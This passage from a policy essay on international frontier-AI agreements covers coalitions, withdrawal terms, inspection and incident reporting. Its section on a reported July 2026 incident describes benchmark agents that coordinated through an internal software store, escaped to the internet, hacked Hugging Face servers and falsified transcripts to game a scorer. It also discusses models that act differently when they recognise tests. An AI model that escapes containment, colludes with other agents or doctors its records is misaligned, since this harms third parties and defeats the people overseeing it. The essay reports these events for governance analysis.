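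One speaker, who had recently visited California, said that people working on frontier models there did not regard the American government as a reliable partner and so wanted middle powers to act. The event's rules kept the speaker anonymous, and a few conversations do not show what most employees think. But middle powers have a practical reason to start early, because they could agree on audit standards, certify each other, share test results and have a working system ready if American policy changed. Trager and colleagues also recommend trying a small group alongside talks on a global one, partly so that delays in the talks do not stop all progress.

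A coalition without the United States would have little leverage. An adviser at the Ottawa meeting told the audience that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The result is similar in the joining game. Without the United States, the coalition could not offer or withhold Nvidia's chips, so the small importer would risk only $0.2 billion by staying out. That is less than the $0.3 billion cost of compliance, so it would no longer join. Joining would be even less attractive if the United States refused to sell chips to members.

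The EU's market would help, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make products that American chip companies need. But threatening to withhold those products would be a serious step against an ally, so a new coalition would probably avoid it. The coalition would do better to make membership useful and keep its burdens on members low before turning to trade bans.

### The case for American leadership

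At a closed lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a coalition led by the United States. According to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*, which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted members to share access to frontier models and trade chips with each other while excluding China. Some of the Ottawa speakers hoped Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, would build a coalition without the United States, but he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

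The case for American leadership rests on Washington's power over the best chips and most of the frontier developers, a power it had just shown with its June order against Anthropic. Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul IA se reunesc la summitul G7* reported that Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said such an order could leave Europe or Canada extremely vulnerable.

But the same order shows why other governments might hesitate to follow. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that nobody would pay for American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. In response, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give approved foreign countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch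 produced no binding outcomes.

A trusted-partner scheme differs from certification because Washington would judge whether the buyers were safe to supply, but nobody would audit American supervision of the sellers. The companies that proposed American leadership would benefit by gaining customers and keeping Chinese rivals short of chips. Belfield's own, more demanding idea for an American-led partnership would include allies in a joint public-private project that carried out the frontier training runs, which might give them real influence over how developers build the models.

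An American-led coalition could easily enforce safety standards, but the current US administration opposes mandatory ones. The middle powers want mandatory standards but can do little to countries outside their group that refuse to adopt them. For now, the middle powers would be wise to accept American offers of access while writing standards that a later US administration could adopt with few changes.

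### What happens when a member leaves

The right exit terms depend on what an agreement is for. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement among the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power used to train a model. Such a cap is meant to be temporary, because governments want the benefits of more powerful AI once developers can build it safely. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap. If the parties cannot agree on conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is a weakness, because a government that wants the cap to end can reject every proposed condition and wait.

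Finke would let a party leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He imagines an outside country that acquires enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so the signatories would be free of the cap before the outsider could use the chips. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

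Members of a certification agreement, by contrast, want AI supervision to continue indefinitely and can keep developing AI, so they would not need to leave quickly to keep pace with an outsider. They would need time to respond if another member left, so a year's notice would suit them better than four months. Membership could have no end date, with standards that expire unless renewed every year or two.

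Past withdrawals show that whether countries stay in an agreement depends heavily on the penalty for leaving. The United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined and left again, and the agreement imposes no trade penalty for leaving. A country that left a certification scheme would lose its certificate and then its market access, without anyone having to vote for sanctions.

That would keep small members in the treaty, but Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, other members could follow one after another. Suppose a member earns $4 billion a year from AI sales to the others, half of it in the EU, and pays $3 billion to comply. It has reason to stay as long as the EU does. If the EU leaves, the certificate protects only $2 billion of sales, so this member leaves too, which shrinks the market for those that remain. The treaty should therefore let members suspend the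 trade bans without ending the audits.

The exit rule for chips should be stricter, because a departing country keeps the chips it has already imported. If deliveries continued during the notice period, the country could stock up before leaving. Members should stop large shipments on the day the country gives notice, and inspectors should keep their access to the chips it already has. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and left in 2003. Many governments, Finke notes, still do not recognise the withdrawal, but that did not prevent North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

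## Where these arrangements would fail for frontier AI

An agreement can last for decades without any member threatening to leave and still do little about the most dangerous models. In the earlier cases, regulators could find the aircraft, bank accounts and uranium, and most of the governments wanted something from each other. Neither condition reliably holds for frontier AI. There are six main weaknesses. The simplest is that the country with the leading developers has not joined.

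### The leading developers' home government stays out

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that set a new record on the index between March 2023 and September 2026 came from an American company. A strict treaty signed in 2023 by every government except the American one would not have bound the home government of any of these companies.

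Google is a partial exception, because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. Britain could pass a law requiring the laboratory's London staff to report incidents and admit inspectors. But the parent company is American and could move sensitive work to California to avoid the rules.

The United States also discourages other governments from regulating its companies. In February 2025 President Trump told his officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought unfair to American firms. That June, Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In August he threatened to impose higher tariffs and restrict American chip exports to countries that kept such taxes or rules.

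The US put more specific pressure on the EU in December 2025. The US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change its approach. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the country.

Most of these disputes were about taxes, competition and online platforms rather than the AI Act. The chip threat matters most here, because a small importer would join a coalition mainly to get chips. If Washington withheld chips from countries that regulate American developers, the importer's need for chips would become its main reason to stay out.

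American decisions can also delay European testing. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

So far the pressure has not stopped the EU from using its powers over frontier developers. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

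The EU can question OpenAI without an agreement with the US government, but agreements with other countries, such as Canada, Japan or Norway, would not let it search a laboratory in California.

### A model that never reached the market

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how much harm a model can do before anyone sells it. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open-weight models and data. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well several of its models could hack. In each task, a model must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof.

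OpenAI ran the models as agents and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and off the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They used an internal software store to leave messages for one another, then exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. There they found passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained more credentials and some private data.

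OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The researchers counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

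Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop it. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security alert led staff to agents probing the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the software store. Staff took the store offline and closed several weaknesses, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

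The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A duty that begins when a model reaches the market would never have applied to it. Even for a model that is released, such a duty can start late, as OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did.

Other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic said in July that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google admitted in September that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies. Since three leading developers have been affected, it would be hard to blame these accidents on one company's carelessness.

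### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on sale, and he reads its cybersecurity and reporting duties as covering only models already on the market.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report this incident, though developers may not have to report future ones. One reason to agree is that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes only the other model, the prototype, as unreleased. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, it had duties for that model, whatever the prototype's status.

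The testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test. OpenAI could say it never planned a real-world test. Hugging Face's engineers might reply that it became a real-world test when it reached their servers.

The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic raises the question of whether its AI Act applies during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says the EU can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the law does not apply to research, testing or development.

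The Commission's reading would be sensible policy, but the exemption's wording does not clearly support it. That reading would also leave out an accident whose effects stayed inside an American laboratory, even if the same model could attack a European hospital a week later.

In practice the Commission heard about the incidents anyway, because OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed it before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, but none about another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act does not make fully clear how serious an incident has to be before companies must report it.

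The EU's Code of Practice sets a deadline of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that neither deadline clearly applies when a model's unintended behavior causes no measurable harm.

Reporting near misses would matter more than shortening the deadlines. If the five-day deadline had run from 5 July, when OpenAI discovered that agents controlled its software store, the AI Office would have received a report by 10 July, one day before the attack on Hugging Face's servers began. A near-miss report in late May would have given everyone more than six weeks' warning.

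An agreement could avoid the legal argument by tying the duty to report to the event instead of the sale. A developer would report whenever a model reached a system it was not supposed to, used credentials without permission, or tampered with its own records. The United States would have to apply this rule to OpenAI's laboratories, but a partner state could adopt it for any developer or data centre on its territory.

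### What an inspector could verify

Even if the United States agreed to inspections, inspectors would find it much easier to count the chips than to establish what they had computed. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The EU, Britain and the United States all lack an independent technical way to check developers' figures for training compute.

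Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia built these counters to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. One proposal would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 0.5% of the chip's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has built a working prototype.

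Electricity is easier to measure. Training BLOOM, an older open model, used an average of about 150 kilowatts, and frontier runs use far more. An inspector could detect a large run from the meter but might mistake it for a climate simulation, and there is no published estimate of how often this would happen.

Software can classify a data centre's work more precisely, but even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when its target is rare. If 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were AI training, and the software misclassified 5% of the training jobs and 5% of the others, it would correctly flag 19 training jobs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Inspectors would have to investigate 68 jobs, only 28% of which would be AI training. They could manage this caseload, provided the operator isn't trying to disguise its work.

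Testing the model itself is also difficult because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Hugging Face agents read the ExploitGym paper and code online and reasoned at length about how the scorer would judge them. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter them. Agents falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though always on a small scale.

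An inspector could underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises some of the tests. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. The inspector would see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests. The chance of seeing none in 50 independent tests would be about 36%, compared with about 0.5% if the model recognised none of them.

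Inspectors could also read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Many of the agents admitted in writing that they were going beyond their task, so a careful reader could have caught them. But OpenAI would have had to find those passages among an enormous number of transcripts while the tests were still running. Küsters also cites research in which models mostly disclosed their cheating less than 20% of the time. Uuk says the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

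Inspection can still be useful despite this evidence. Ansari argues that governance hardware should reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, rather than be impossible to tamper with. Inspectors could compare the electricity bill, chip records, model transcripts and staff interviews, and a company trying to deceive them would have to falsify all four consistently. For a dangerous model, though, finding no problems should count for little unless the inspectors can show that they would probably have found any that existed.

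### Treaties change more slowly than models

The leading model on Epoch's index has changed about every seven weeks. A treaty update that takes twelve months would therefore span about seven changes (52 ÷ 7 ≈ 7.4). Several procedures in the earlier cases take much longer:

| Procedure | Time | Changes of leader at this pace |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional approval of an EEA decision, if on time | 6 months | About 4 |
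| A twelve-month treaty update | 1 year | About 7 |
| Swiss constitutional approval without a referendum | Up to 2 years | About 15 |
| Swiss constitutional approval with a referendum | Up to 3 years | About 22 |
| The Data Governance Act's route to the EEA joint decision | 3.5 years | About 26 |
| Longest gap between reviews of an adequacy decision | 4 years | About 30 |

These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A new leading model may be only slightly better than the old one, and most new models don't need new rules. Negotiators have to plan for new kinds of behaviour, which appear less regularly. A treaty written in 2025 might well have covered an agent that hacks a website, but probably not hundreds of agents organising themselves through a software store.

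Technical limits also become outdated at different speeds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. If the compute used for frontier models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow tenfold in about 20 months (3.3 doublings), and the new threshold will then be as far below the frontier as the old one was when it was replaced. A threshold that nobody updates covers more and more ordinary models, which wastes inspectors' time. It can also miss a dangerous model that was trained unusually efficiently or on a larger model's outputs.

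A treaty could keep its duties general and put numbers and test methods in an annex that a joint committee can change within weeks. The aviation agreement between the EU and the United States works roughly like this. But a partner state may be reluctant to let a committee of officials rewrite duties its parliament approved, especially if the other side's experts dominate the committee.

A compromise would let urgent changes take effect immediately and lapse after six months unless both governments confirmed them. Either side could also immediately refuse to rely on an evaluation if it found the method outdated. That would be much quicker than amending the treaty and would still leave the incident reports and inspections in place.

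### Open models, theft and relocation

In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, if a treaty held back a closed model for a year, people could download a comparable open model for the last eight months of that year. The lag is only a rough guide, since a particular skill such as hacking may spread faster or slower than general ability. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

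A developer outside the agreement could publish such a model without breaking any promise. Partner states could ban the model, but their police could not find every copy, and a criminal abroad would ignore the ban.

Theft could spread a closed model even faster. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI does not report that anyone stole a model, but it has since tightened access to model parameters. If agents that weren't trying to steal a model could get that far, a foreign intelligence service might get much further.

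A developer can also move its training to a country with weaker rules. It could build its next data centre there, though it could not easily move an existing one that uses as much electricity as a city. Ansari notes that software is also worse at recognising a training run split between cloud companies.

Partner states would still have some control over large-scale use, because running hundreds of copies of an open-weight model for days takes a lot of chips. The agents that did most of the damage in July used an unusually large amount of computing for their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation alone used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing services. A criminal with a few rented machines could not easily repeat the attack on that scale, and a cloud company might notice if they rented thousands.

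That offers much less protection against biological weapons, because someone who needs only a few good answers can get them from one copy of a model on a modest computer. To prevent this, governments would have to act before the model's parameters became public. The agreement might be most useful for providing early warning that a model can help make such weapons, while its developer can still decide not to publish it.

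Four months can also be enough time to prepare. If testers find that a new closed model can exploit a common kind of software flaw, software companies in every partner state can start fixing it before open-weight models can do the same. The testers would have to share the finding quickly and in enough detail to be useful, which many confidentiality agreements would currently prevent.

### Suspending a model that people rely on

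The agreements on aircraft and tax reporting let one side stop relying on the other. A government would find it much harder to do so if its hospitals, banks and ministries ran on the partner's models, and the partner would know that. A partner whose economy depended on a dangerous model might also prefer losing recognition abroad to switching it off at home.

Suppose customers in the EU would lose €50 million a day if they had to replace a model with the next best one. A 90-day suspension would cost them €4.5 billion. If regulators feared an accident that would cost €100 billion, the suspension would have to reduce the chance of that accident by more than 4.5 percentage points to be worth it. Testers could rarely prove a reduction that large, and the developer's lobbyists would point out the certain loss every day.

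The EU's record supports this worry. The Commission left Safe Harbour in force for two years after finding serious faults in it, even though European companies could have replaced an American data processor more easily than they could replace a model built into all their software.

When the American order against Anthropic shut down two models worldwide in June 2026, the United States still had other leading models at home. A country without any would give up more by suspending a model, so its threat to do so is less believable.

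Regulators could make suspension cheaper by requiring hospitals and banks to keep a second supplier and practise switching to it, as well-run companies do with other essential software. If this cut the loss from €50 million a day to €5 million, the same suspension would need to reduce the chance of the accident by only 0.45 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Regulators could also refuse a new version while leaving the old one available, so customers would lose only an improvement. GovAI's data on delayed releases suggest that Europeans can tolerate this. Frequent releases make treaties hard to update, but they help here because a regulator gets another chance to refuse every few months, before anyone depends on the new model.

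Refusing new versions would not help if the danger lay in a model that people had already used for a year. An agreement could then allow narrower restrictions, such as barring the model from acting as an agent on outside systems but letting it answer questions. Both sides should agree in advance which findings would trigger these restrictions, because neither will want to decide during a crisis.

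### What willing states could still secure

Countries that wanted to cooperate could start with a shared team of evaluators. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the bloc's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office as a whole employs around 125. Britain, Canada, Japan and others could lend the office specialists or test the same model for different dangers. If the Commission appointed them as its independent experts, their work would not depend entirely on a developer's invitation.

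The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is a good guide to the terms such a team would need. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts. To read them all, each would have needed to get through about 72 very long transcripts a day. Instead, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI also chose which dates the researchers could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say OpenAI was very forthcoming, invited them back twice when they asked for more data, and removed nothing important without saying so. But they admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Investigators with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about that.

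The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for signs of similar behaviour. Partner states could write these powers into their laws and agree to let investigators from one country work in another. They should also require companies to preserve the evidence, because a developer could otherwise delete a prototype, perhaps for good safety reasons, before anyone outside the company had examined it.

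Incident reporting needs even less help from the United States, because victims can report too. Hugging Face discovered and announced its own break-in days before OpenAI understood what had happened. Partner states could require hacked companies on their territory to report signs of AI agents to a shared centre. If half of all serious incidents reached a system in a partner state, and victims there noticed and reported 80% of them, governments would hear about 40% of all serious incidents without relying on the developer.

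*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. Küsters notes that independent accident investigators in aviation look into test flights as well as certified aircraft. Partner states could copy this when writing their own rules. AI investigators would then need the power to examine a failed test even if the developer had never sold the model.

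Data-centre inspection depends on which country hosts the machines. A coalition cannot inspect a data centre in Texas, but it can set conditions for one in Norway, Canada or the United Arab Emirates, even if an American company rents it. The conditions could require the owner to record large computing jobs, keep the records for several years and give inspectors access after an incident. Developers would probably accept these duties more readily if every partner state imposed the same ones, though some would still prefer to build elsewhere.

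Regulators might learn most from records of chip supply. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could require these records from their manufacturers without threatening to stop sales. Suppose the records showed that a region had received a million advanced chips, but its declared data centres held only 900,000. If each of the missing 100,000 chips could perform 10^15 operations per second and ran at a quarter of full speed, together they could reach the AI Act's compute threshold in less than five days. Most of them might be in warehouses or undeclared offices, but inspectors could use the discrepancy to decide where to start asking.
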